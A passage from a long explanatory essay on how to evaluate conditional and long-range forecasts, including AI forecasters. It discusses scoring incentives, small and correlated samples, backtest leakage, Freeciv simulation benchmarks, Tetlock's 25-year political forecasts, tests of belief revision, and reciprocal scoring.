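| 30% (honest) | 40% | 0.21 | 0.084 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.27 | 0.027 |

The dishonest report cuts the expected penalty by two thirds because it makes the forecast likely to be void. If the scoring rule gives rewards instead of penalties, forecasters want the condition to be met so that they receive the reward. Decision markets have this problem when traders can influence the decision.

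A forecaster may also be able to influence the outcome by means other than the forecast. An engineer who can postpone the test could announce a 95% chance that the operators will be ready, then keep postponing it until they are. The forecast would be accurate, but the operators couldn't use it to judge how they would fare if the capability arrived without warning.

### How much data the rule throws away

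If forecasters answer 100 questions whose conditions each have a 20% chance, only about 20 of the answers get a score. The standard error, which measures how far an observed frequency typically strays from the true one by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For events with a true chance near 10%, that gives

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) = 0.067

or about 7 percentage points. If two of the 20 events happen, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 32%. Cutting the standard error to 2 points takes 0.09 / 0.02² = 225 scored questions, or about 1,125 asked.

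| Chance of each condition | Scored out of 100 | Standard error near 10% | Questions to ask for a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 4 points | 450 |
| 20% | 20 | 7 points | 1,125 |
| 5% | 5 | 13 points | 4,500 |

Real collections are much smaller. Metaculus planned to ask about 60 pairs over 14 months in its *Conditional Cup* (2023), a conditional forecasting tournament. If each condition had a 20% chance of being met, about 12 of the scores would come from the "if it happens" side and 48 from the other. Sorting the 12 into five levels of stated probability would leave two or three forecasts in each.

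Conditional questions also need two rulings, one on whether the condition was met and one on the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions that software resolved by searching the web. At 5% per ruling, nearly a tenth of the scored questions would have at least one wrong ruling.

### Many questions, one history

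Even 1,125 questions about AI might not be enough, because one technical advance or one new law could push dozens of the answers in the same direction. If every two outcomes have the same correlation ρ, the variance of the observed frequency is

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance for independent outcomes. The brackets account for each outcome moving together with the other n − 1. Dividing n by the brackets gives the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information. With 20 outcomes and an assumed correlation of 0.3,

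20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20 / 6.7 ≈ 3

For probabilities near 10%, the standard error rises from 7 percentage points to 17. Asking more questions hardly helps, since even 225 scored outcomes would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes, so reaching 225 would require a correlation below about 0.4%.

Some of the experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted would treat the underestimates of AI progress made between 2022 and 2026 as one big correlated failure and expect forecasters to do better later. Others think the usual method of starting from historical base rates works badly for AI. A record equivalent to about three independent outcomes is too small to show which group is right.

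The conditions can also be correlated. Suppose there are 100 questions whose conditions will all be met if AI progress is rapid and all go unmet otherwise. If rapid progress has a 20% chance, the expected number of scored questions is 20, but the actual number will be either 100 or zero.

When all the questions resolve in the same history, scoring also rewards gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe an AI system that answers questions about American politics in 2025 before the winner of the 2024 election is known. An honest forecast averages over both possible winners, but a system that treats one of them as certain to win is more likely to come top of a leaderboard. In this invented example, each candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and each event has a 90% chance under one winner and a 10% chance under the other.

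| Strategy | Average Brier score if the guess is right | If it is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Guess the winner and say 90% | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Answer a conditional pair, 90% and 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The gambler has a far worse average score than the honest forecaster but still beats it half the time, so if many systems compete, the winner may well be an overconfident one that got lucky. Paleka and colleagues say it's unclear whether current AI forecasters gamble in this way. Conditional pairs remove most of the incentive to gamble, because an honest forecaster can give an answer for each outcome, and only the answer for the outcome that occurs is scored. A gambler could still gain on the question about the election itself, but that would be one question among many.

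### Calibration where the condition failed

A good record on the scored forecasts, whose conditions were met, may not extend to the void ones, whose conditions failed. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines predictions as calibrated on a particular set of events if they add up to the number of those events that happen. The scored and void forecasts are different sets, so predictions can be calibrated on one but not the other.

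The forecasts that can be scored usually differ from the full set, since the conditions that come true are mostly the ones that were likely from the start. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 conditional questions and says 30% every time. The forecasts are right when the condition is likely, because likely conditions resemble things the forecaster has seen before, but badly wrong when it is unlikely.

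| Conditions | Asked | Stated | True chance if the condition happens | Expected to be scored | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (80% each) | 50 | 30% | 30% | 40 | 12 |
| Unlikely (5% each) | 50 | 30% | 60% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| All | 100 | 30% | 45% | 42.5 | 13.5 |

Half of the forecaster's answers are too low by a factor of two, yet the expected record of 13.5 events in 42.5 forecasts, or 32%, looks almost perfectly calibrated. The low answers are about surprising developments, where a planner has the least experience of their own to rely on.

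Höltgen also proves that choosing the policy with the higher expected utility really does lead to the better total result, provided that the predictions for both policies are calibrated across events that matter equally to the person choosing. Once a government has adopted one policy, only the forecasts for that policy get a score. Its advisers could have an excellent record on adopted policies and still be systematically wrong about the rejected ones. (What would have happened under a rejected policy is a causal question, which even a calibrated conditional forecast may not answer.)

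### What automated forecasters add

The forecasting company FutureSearch sells automated conditional forecasts. According to its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the user supplies a condition and the system forecasts the outcome with and without it, producing the two forecasts jointly to keep them coherent. The user can apply one condition to a list of companies or give each company its own.

A tester can easily ask 1,125 questions, but the answers will be correlated because they all come from a single history. Mixing subjects, such as elections, harvests and football, can reduce the correlation. The tester then has to assume that a system with a good record on football is equally good on AI.

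On ordinary questions, AI systems have improved quickly. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. Nine months later, their employer, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Conditional questions seem to be harder. The most direct evidence is still the institute's earlier finding that AI systems did significantly worse on them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the systems of the time did not seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts there expected gradual improvement, without a sudden moment when conditional forecasts become as good as ordinary ones. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with an AI forecasting company, judged AI forecasters close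 to human performance but noted that they still sometimes fail to apply probability correctly.

### Consistency checks

A consistency check, like the coherence test for human answers, works even on forecasts that will end up void. Suppose an AI system gives A a 40% chance, B a 30% chance if A happens, and "A and B" a 20% chance. The last number should be 12% (0.4 × 0.3). Someone who treats the three answers as prices for tickets that pay $1 can sell "A and B", buy "B if A" with a refund if A fails, and buy 0.3 of a ticket on A. The table shows the profit in cents.

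| What happens | Sell "A and B" | Buy "B if A" | Buy 0.3 of "A" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −80 | +70 | +18 | +8 |
| A without B | +20 | −30 | +18 | +8 |
| No A | +20 | 0 (refund) | −12 | +8 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities contradict each other.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured a model's incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its forecasts. They collected 365,100 forecasts of stock returns from 15 models, usually asking each question in a separate session. The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, would have lost about 0.2 cents per dollar staked, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, about 20 cents. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the researchers added questions about two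 stocks moving together. Conditional forecasts may have the same problem, since they also depend on how two events are related. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have learned the actual stock returns in training, which would distort their accuracy scores, but the coherence scores don't depend on the returns. A consistency check is therefore an easy way to find bad forecasters. It can't identify good ones because, as Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain of something absurd can be perfectly coherent. A system that produces both branches together, as FutureSearch's does, should pass some of these checks automatically, so passing them is weaker evidence of good judgement.

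### Backtests and leaked answers

In a backtest, a developer asks an AI system about past events as if they had not happened yet. This produces thousands of scores at once, but the system's training data may already contain the answers.

A system can sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that it has already been settled. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question was settled by 2025, she must have died before turning 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had a similar flaw.

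Search engines can also leak information about later events. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A model's training data may also extend past its official cutoff date. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a cutoff of October 2023, but it gave the correct date of a November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents when the prompt included the claim that its cutoff was November. The answer may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a visit in October.

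Small leaks of answers matter when the best forecasters have similar scores. If leaked answers let a system with a true Brier score of 0.101 answer a tenth of the questions perfectly, its score would fall to about 0.091. That drop is half the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025. The institute's own benchmark mostly avoids this problem by using questions about events that haven't happened yet.

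Leakage can still affect a backtest that uses conditional questions. The backtest can score only forecasts whose condition was met, and the outcomes of those may be in the system's training data. Forecasts whose condition was not met are void, so they have no outcome to leak or to score.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions that the tester could have settled by now, whichever answer had turned out to be true. They also note that a model's release date is a firmer limit on its knowledge than its official cutoff. A tester who follows this advice with a new model can ask only about the few weeks or months since its release.

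### Worlds that researchers can rerun

In a simulated world, a model can't have learned the outcomes during training, and forecasts can be scored both with and without the condition. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark based on the strategy game Freeciv. The AI system reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts what will have happened by various later turns, up to turn 270. Researchers can replay a saved game with one change, so they can score forecasts for both versions.

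Lee and colleagues tried two changes, turning a civilisation into a republic and giving it 500 gold. On their measure, all nine models tested made better forecasts on average when told about the change. The researchers call this a demonstration, and it concerns changes that the experimenter imposes. Testing ordinary conditional forecasts would require a large collection of games in which the condition sometimes arises by itself, and the first release doesn't include one. Its 4,655 yes/no questions also come from only 11 games. If outcomes within a game had a correlation of 0.3, those questions would provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

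*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 475 Freeciv worlds and eleven AI models. It continues saved games with no change, with a real change, and with a placebo change that should make little or no difference. Its main score compares the effect a model predicts with the effect that occurred. If a change adds ten cities, a prediction of eight extra cities scores 0.8, a prediction of no effect scores 0, and a prediction of 25 scores −0.5.

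In the main setting, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the change. Most models guessed the direction of the effect correctly more often than chance, but they exaggerated its size and moved their forecasts as much after a placebo as after a real change. Models that were good at ordinary forecasts weren't consistently good at this. One model did better, scoring 0.13, when it had tools and a manual of the game's rules and of patterns from 447 other worlds, but nobody has a comparable manual for AI policy. Li and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the game would score only 0.39, because chance affects every replay.

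Lee and colleagues had found a more reassuring result. A placebo barely changed the average Brier score of Claude Opus 4.5, which was 0.165 with the placebo and 0.169 without it. But they tested only one model, and an average score can stay the same while individual forecasts change, so the larger study deserves more weight. Anyone who asks an AI system how a new law would affect readiness should also ask about a condition that can't matter, such as a change in the law's title, and see how far the forecast moves.

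Yes/no questions can also hide how far a forecast misses. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast quantities whose growth speeds up and may then suddenly stop. The models gave a range of possible values for each quantity, and the researchers scored the whole range, which amounts to adding up Brier scores for every possible threshold. On the longest Freeciv forecasts, more capable models did worse on this score (a rank correlation of −0.42) but better on yes/no questions (+0.45). The more capable models had raised the top of their ranges to follow the growth, and missed by a long way when it ended.

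The researchers found the same pattern in simulated epidemics, but not when growth was steady. It also appeared in real data on COVID-19, measles, American house prices and hyperinflation. Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. In a forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, then gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

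Losses from AI-enabled cybercrime could grow quickly after a capability arrives and fall once defences work. If a tester asks only whether losses will pass $50 billion, a model that predicts $60 billion and one that predicts $6 trillion will get much the same score, so the tester should also ask for the amount.

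## Testing calibration over horizons of many years

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until 2050, but some long-range forecasts from past decades are now old enough to check.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about world politics in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In both years, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chances of 40 possible changes to national borders, through secession, war or negotiation.

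The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of these counted as experts on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group as experts on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. They wanted subjects where between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years, and where known causes, such as an existing weapons programme, help forecasters predict those changes. Nobody can predict who will be president of the United States in 25 years, so failing at that question would prove little. Whether Iceland will build a nuclear weapon is too easy to predict.

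The table shows average Brier scores. The base-rate column shows the score from always forecasting the frequency that was later observed, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Base rate | Non-specialists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
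| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts on nuclear weapons did better than non-specialists at every horizon, but experts on borders did no better at any of them. On borders, experts and non-specialists both still did slightly better than the base rate after 25 years.

Experts might have correctly predicted more of the actual changes simply by predicting change more often. In the percentages below, a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction that the change will happen, and forecasts of exactly 50% are left out.

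| | Nuclear, experts | Nuclear, non-specialists | Borders, experts | Borders, non-specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of change that were wrong | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Hits: real changes that forecasters predicted | 74% | 41% | 37% | 34% |
| False alarms: non-changes predicted as changes | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Tetlock and colleagues call the first row the false positive rate, but that term usually refers to the last row. By the usual definition, nuclear experts and non-specialists raised false alarms about equally often, but the experts identified far more of the countries that did go on to test a bomb.

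Calibration hardly differed between experts and non-specialists. On nuclear questions, the calibration part of the Brier score was 0.002 for experts and 0.003 for non-specialists, a typical gap of about 5 percentage points between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. That gap is small for a forecast of 50% but large for events that happen about 8% of the time. The direction of the error depended on the subject. Over 25 years, forecasts of new nuclear powers were 6 points too high on average, and forecasts of border changes were 3 points too low. Lowering all long-range forecasts of change to correct for exaggeration would therefore have made the border forecasts worse.

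The evidence for the experts' advantage is weak relative to the number of forecasts. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as independent, although the same few events determine many of the outcomes. Single rulings also affect the scores. If the judges had counted the border between China and India as changed, the 25-year Brier score for borders would have risen from 0.15 to 0.17.

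The probability scale also went up in steps of 10 points, and the researchers told forecasters to answer zero if they thought the chance was closer to 0% than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, and nobody can tell whether a forecaster who gave that answer meant 4% or one in a million. Losing that distinction would be a serious problem for forecasts of AI catastrophes.

The study shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of AI, which moves quickly and has no long record of similar cases. Tetlock and colleagues also say that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history.

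### Why most older forecasts are hard to score

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser looked for larger collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, because Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know how far to trust its own forecasts. His review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that it is hard to learn much from those collections.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a chess computer would qualify, or a program that can only pass IQ tests. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store "with wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The internet was growing throughout that period, so whether the forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions.

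Even exactly worded forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers who later checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from the age of 15. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, researchers found sources with figures for other years but not for 2000.

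Most of the old forecasts also lack probabilities, and words like "likely" are too vague to stand in for numbers, so nobody can check their calibration. Judging whether a correct forecast took any skill also requires a simple method to compare it against, such as extending the previous trend.

Muehlhauser noticed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list predictions that look prescient in hindsight, while sceptics list famous failures. Even an accurate list of either kind doesn't show how often forecasters are right. To measure calibration, a judge needs every forecast in a collection that was chosen before the outcomes were known.

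Tetlock's forecasts, which had numerical probabilities and fixed questions, came closest to meeting these requirements. However, most of the 25-year forecasts had not yet been resolved when Muehlhauser wrote.

### Economic series that go back 150 years

Economists can make up for the shortage of old forecasts by applying today's models to old data. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2024), Lunsford and West used 136 annual data series on variables such as economic growth, inflation and interest rates, from up to 18 countries per variable. Most of the series run from the 1870s to 2020.

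Each model received the first 48 years of a series and forecast the series' average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. The test then moved forward a year at a time until the data ran out. Each forecast included an interval meant to contain the true average 68% of the time, so a model is well calibrated if about 68% of its intervals do.

Two simple models did well on different kinds of data. An autoregression assumes that a variable tends to return to its average after a shock, as growth rates do. A random walk assumes that shocks are permanent, which suits variables like interest rates that can drift for decades. The table gives the median share of intervals that contained the true value, with the range for the middle half of the samples in brackets.

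| Model and data | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, variables that return to an average | 70% (61–80%) | 66% (53–78%) | 54% (28–80%) |
| Random walk, variables that wander | 70% (58–77%) | 72% (39–84%) | 78% (44–89%) |
| Autoregression, variables that wander | 55% (45–65%) | 40% (27–58%) | 31% (24–50%) |

Lunsford and West judged the models in the first two rows reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but judged no model well calibrated at 50. They repeated the claim for 10 and 25 years in the version published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2026. However, coverage can vary widely between samples even when the median is near 68%. At 25 years, a quarter of the random-walk samples had coverage of 39% or less, and another quarter had 84% or more.

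Even 150 years of data provides few separate tests of long-range forecasts. The forecasts for 1919–1928 and 1920–1929 share nine years, so they are nearly the same test. For economic growth in one country, there are at most ten ten-year forecasts that don't overlap, four 25-year ones and two 50-year ones. Data from many countries helps, but less than it seems, because a world war or a depression hits most of them at once. The researchers tested 68% intervals instead of the more familiar 95% ones because so little data contains too few extreme outcomes to test 95% intervals reliably.

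The last row of the table, where choosing the wrong kind of model cut coverage at 25 years to 40%, is the most worrying for AI. Economists have a century of data to help them choose a model, but nobody has a comparable record for AI capabilities or the defences against them, so a forecaster can't be sure whether a recent burst of progress will fade or persist.

### Comparing short and long horizons

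One way to estimate how quickly foresight fades is to plot accuracy against horizon for a large set of resolved forecasts. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, tried this with roughly 45,000 forecasts each from Metaculus and PredictionBook, an older site for hobbyists. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, so forecasts made further ahead on PredictionBook were very slightly more accurate.

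When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, those made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate on both sites. The overall comparison mixes questions of different difficulty, because people ask different things about next month and about the next decade, so it doesn't show that people forecast ten years ahead as accurately as ten days.

In an invented case, forecasters answer 90 questions about close elections a month ahead, with an average Brier score of 0.20. They also answer ten questions about borders, scoring 0.08 ten years ahead and 0.02 one month ahead.

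| Horizon | Elections | Borders | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Ten years | Not asked | 0.08 | 0.08 |

On borders, the only subject with forecasts at both horizons, forecasters' error was four times as large at ten years as at one month, although the last column makes them look more accurate at ten years.

Extrapolating such data gives absurd results. niplav fitted curves to the scores to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance. For all PredictionBook forecasts together, the estimate was 18 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another. Averaged over separate questions, the estimate with the first type was about 10²¹ years, far longer than the age of the universe.

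Tetlock used the same list of countries at every horizon, which removes much of the difference in difficulty between short-range and long-range questions, but not all of it. More countries change over 25 years than over 5, so the questions get harder even if forecasters know just as much. Experts' skill at forecasting nuclear status faded with time if measured by Brier score alone, which worsened from 0.02 at 5 years to 0.05 at 25, but grew if measured against the base rate. They had no visible advantage over the base rate at 5 years and halved its error at 25.

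*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers usually adjust accuracy scores for question difficulty. Subtracting the average forecaster's score on each question is a good way to find the best forecasters. But it can't show how accuracy changes with horizon, because if everyone is less accurate when forecasting ten years ahead, the average score gets worse too and the subtraction hides the decline.

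Scoring a long study before it ends is misleading in a different way. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening by 2036. By 2030, ten of the events may have happened, so those questions resolve "yes", but the other 90 can't resolve "no" until 2036. Anyone who scored only the resolved questions in 2030 would find that events given a 20% chance happened every time. To avoid this, a judge has to wait for the deadline or use questions with earlier deadlines.

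### Milestones on the way

Questions with earlier deadlines can serve as milestones for the long one. In the power-grid example, the operators might attempt a four-hour drill before the 48-hour one. Assuming the capability arrives, a forecaster gives the short drill a 50% chance of success, and gives the full drill a 50% chance if the operators pass the short one and a 10% chance if they fail it. These last two average to the original 30%.

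The short drill gives an early score for the 50% forecast, but it informs the final forecast only if the two drills are linked. If the forecaster had put the full drill at 31% after a pass and 29% after a failure, the short drill's result would hardly change the final forecast. The forecaster also has to state the link beforehand, because otherwise someone who wants to keep their 30% can always find a reason why the short drill didn't count.

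The milestone doesn't test its link to the long-term outcome, even when that link is strong. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of being a nuclear power within ten years. One thinks the regime will probably collapse but will almost certainly get the bomb if it survives. The other thinks the regime will almost certainly survive but probably won't get the bomb. The regime survived and tested a weapon in 2006.

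| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the regime survives | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of the bomb if it survives | 90% | 20% |
| Overall chance of the bomb | 18% | 18% |
| Brier score for survival | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Brier score for the bomb, given survival | 0.01 | 0.64 |

A judge who used survival as the milestone would have trusted the second forecaster, who was badly wrong about the bomb. An AI forecaster could similarly predict every benchmark score correctly and still misjudge what those scores mean for real attacks. The novice trial in biosecurity began to test the link between the two.

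Milestones can instead help a reader decide which forecasters to believe, but only if skill carries over to the longer horizon and the better forecasters disagree with the rest. In 1997, Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Experts on nuclear weapons gave 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody has used one, so the experts have better scores so far. But for the next 50 and 100 years, the experts gave 29% and 40% and the others gave 30% and 42%, so knowing who had the better record changes the long-range estimate by a point or two.

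The experts' better record could also be luck. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others, because they had given it a lower chance.

### Testing how forecasters revise

A forecast for 2040 may change dozens of times before anyone learns the outcome. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a way to test such revisions without knowing the outcome or the right forecast.

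A forecaster who uses information well can't predict the direction of their own next revision. If they expect to say 40% next month, they should say 40% now. Forecasts should therefore move only when the forecaster learns something, and on average learning makes people more certain. The test checks whether, over many questions, the average movement in forecasts equals the average fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, and it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

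A line of algebra shows why. If the forecast changes from p to r, then

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, p − r averages zero for a forecaster who can't predict their own revisions, so both sides average zero at every step.

Suppose a forecast goes from 0.3 to 0.5, then to 0.2, then to 0.6. The movement is

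0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.29

Uncertainty rises by 0.03, from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The forecaster has changed their mind a great deal and is less sure than before.

A perfectly rational forecaster could follow this path, even though it looks bad. In a hypothetical example, the first piece of news has a 60% chance of raising the forecast to 0.5 and a 40% chance of ruling the event out. From 0.5, the forecast is equally likely to go to 0.8 or 0.2. From 0.2, it has a one-in-three chance of going to 0.6 and otherwise drops to zero. At each step, the possible new forecasts average to the old one.

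| Path | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0 | 40% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 30% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 20% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 | 10% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Average | | 0.138 | 0.138 |

The suspicious path occurs one time in ten, and the other paths offset it. A single path is evidence only if its total movement is very large. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for a forecast that starts at 50%, a total movement above 2.69 occurs less than 5% of the time. Reaching that total takes 11 swings of 50 percentage points each.

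The test is more useful with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to nearly 300 questions from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that Moore and colleagues analysed for calibration. Forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports-betting exchange passed the test on average after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

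Too much movement in forecasts suggests that people overreact to news or forget what they knew before, while too little suggests that they cling to their first view. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone forecasting AI progress who makes large revisions after every product launch but barely any after a decisive experiment might therefore pass a test of total movement, because the two errors can cancel out.

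The test also needs a lot of movement. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the standard version only when total movement across all questions is at least 3. At the table's average of 0.138 per question, that takes about 22 questions, and more if the same news changes the forecasts on many of them. Revising a risk from 5% to 4% adds only 0.0001, so it would take 30,000 such revisions to reach 3.

A forecaster can pass this test without being calibrated. Someone who gives every question a 30% probability and never revises it shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so they pass until the outcomes are known, even if the events happen 60% of the time. The test can detect poor responses to news, but not initial forecasts that were wrong and never revised.

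Conditional forecasts need extra care because a rational one can drift in a predictable direction. In the first table, the capability had a 40% chance of arriving, and the defence had a 30% chance of being ready if the capability arrived. Suppose we will learn next year whether AI progress is fast or slow, and that the two are equally likely.

| News | Chance | Capability arrives | Defence ready, if it arrives |
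|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Slow progress | 50% | 20% | 60% |

These figures are consistent with the original ones, since the chance of both events is 12% either way. But the conditional forecast is equally likely to become 20% or 60%, which averages 40% rather than the original 30%. This drift disappears if a judge looks only at futures in which the capability arrives. Three quarters of those have fast progress, and 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. A judge should therefore run the revision test on conditional forecasts whose condition came true, or on the joint forecasts.

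Many AI forecasters publish only a median arrival date, and a record of how that date moved is not enough for this test. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so a reader can tell a large change from a small one, but whether a change in a date is large depends on how uncertain the forecaster was. A ten-year shift is large for someone who was sure of the date to within two years, and small for someone whose range covered two centuries. For forecasts stated as expected values, Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence is too erratic to be rational if the forecaster's uncertainty is unknown.

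A forecaster's median arrival date can also move predictably without any error. If a capability has the same chance of arriving in every year, the median is always the same number of years away, so it moves one year later for each year that passes without the capability. Critics might accuse the forecaster of repeatedly postponing the date, even though the forecaster's view has not changed. To make the test possible, forecasters have to publish the probability of arrival by fixed dates, or the whole distribution, each time they update.

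### Rewarding forecasts of other forecasters

Some questions will not be resolved within the forecasters' lifetimes, if ever. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed paying people to predict each other's forecasts. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest earn the most.

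Working out the right answer is meant to be the best way to guess what careful people will say, but other strategies can also win. In the researchers' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, the others have to do it too, provided they expect it to lead to the same answer.

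The researchers ran a randomised experiment on questions whose answers could be checked. They rewarded one group with reciprocal scoring and another with a proper scoring rule based on the outcomes, while a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Each question asked them to assume that the government adopted the policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same, so that they estimated the policy's effect. The forecasters converged on a ranking of the policies that the researchers think holds up well in hindsight.

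The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards shared mistakes. Suppose everybody in the other group believes that a defence has a 10% chance of working, and one forecaster has good reason to say 30%. Under a squared-error score, the forecaster is penalised 0.04 for saying 30% and nothing for saying 10%, so they score better by hiding what they know. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with good records have little reason to expect bias in each other. That is a fair answer for questions like those on which they earned their records, but nobody has such a record for AI in 2050, and a shared blind spot there is quite likely.

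Forecasters face a similar problem when deciding whether to use private knowledge. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it, so Karger and colleagues think forecasters usually do better by using the information. But someone who finds the article must also persuade many teammates before the group's median moves, which is why the researchers want large teams that share what they find.

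The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try as hard as an ordinary score does. It couldn't show that a group's median forecast for 2050 is calibrated, because the questions in the first study had known answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend such measures as a supplement to objective scores. If a survey also asks for each person's own probability, anyone whose answer differs from their prediction of the group's median is claiming that the group is wrong, and a later judge can check whether they were right.

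### What a later judge will need

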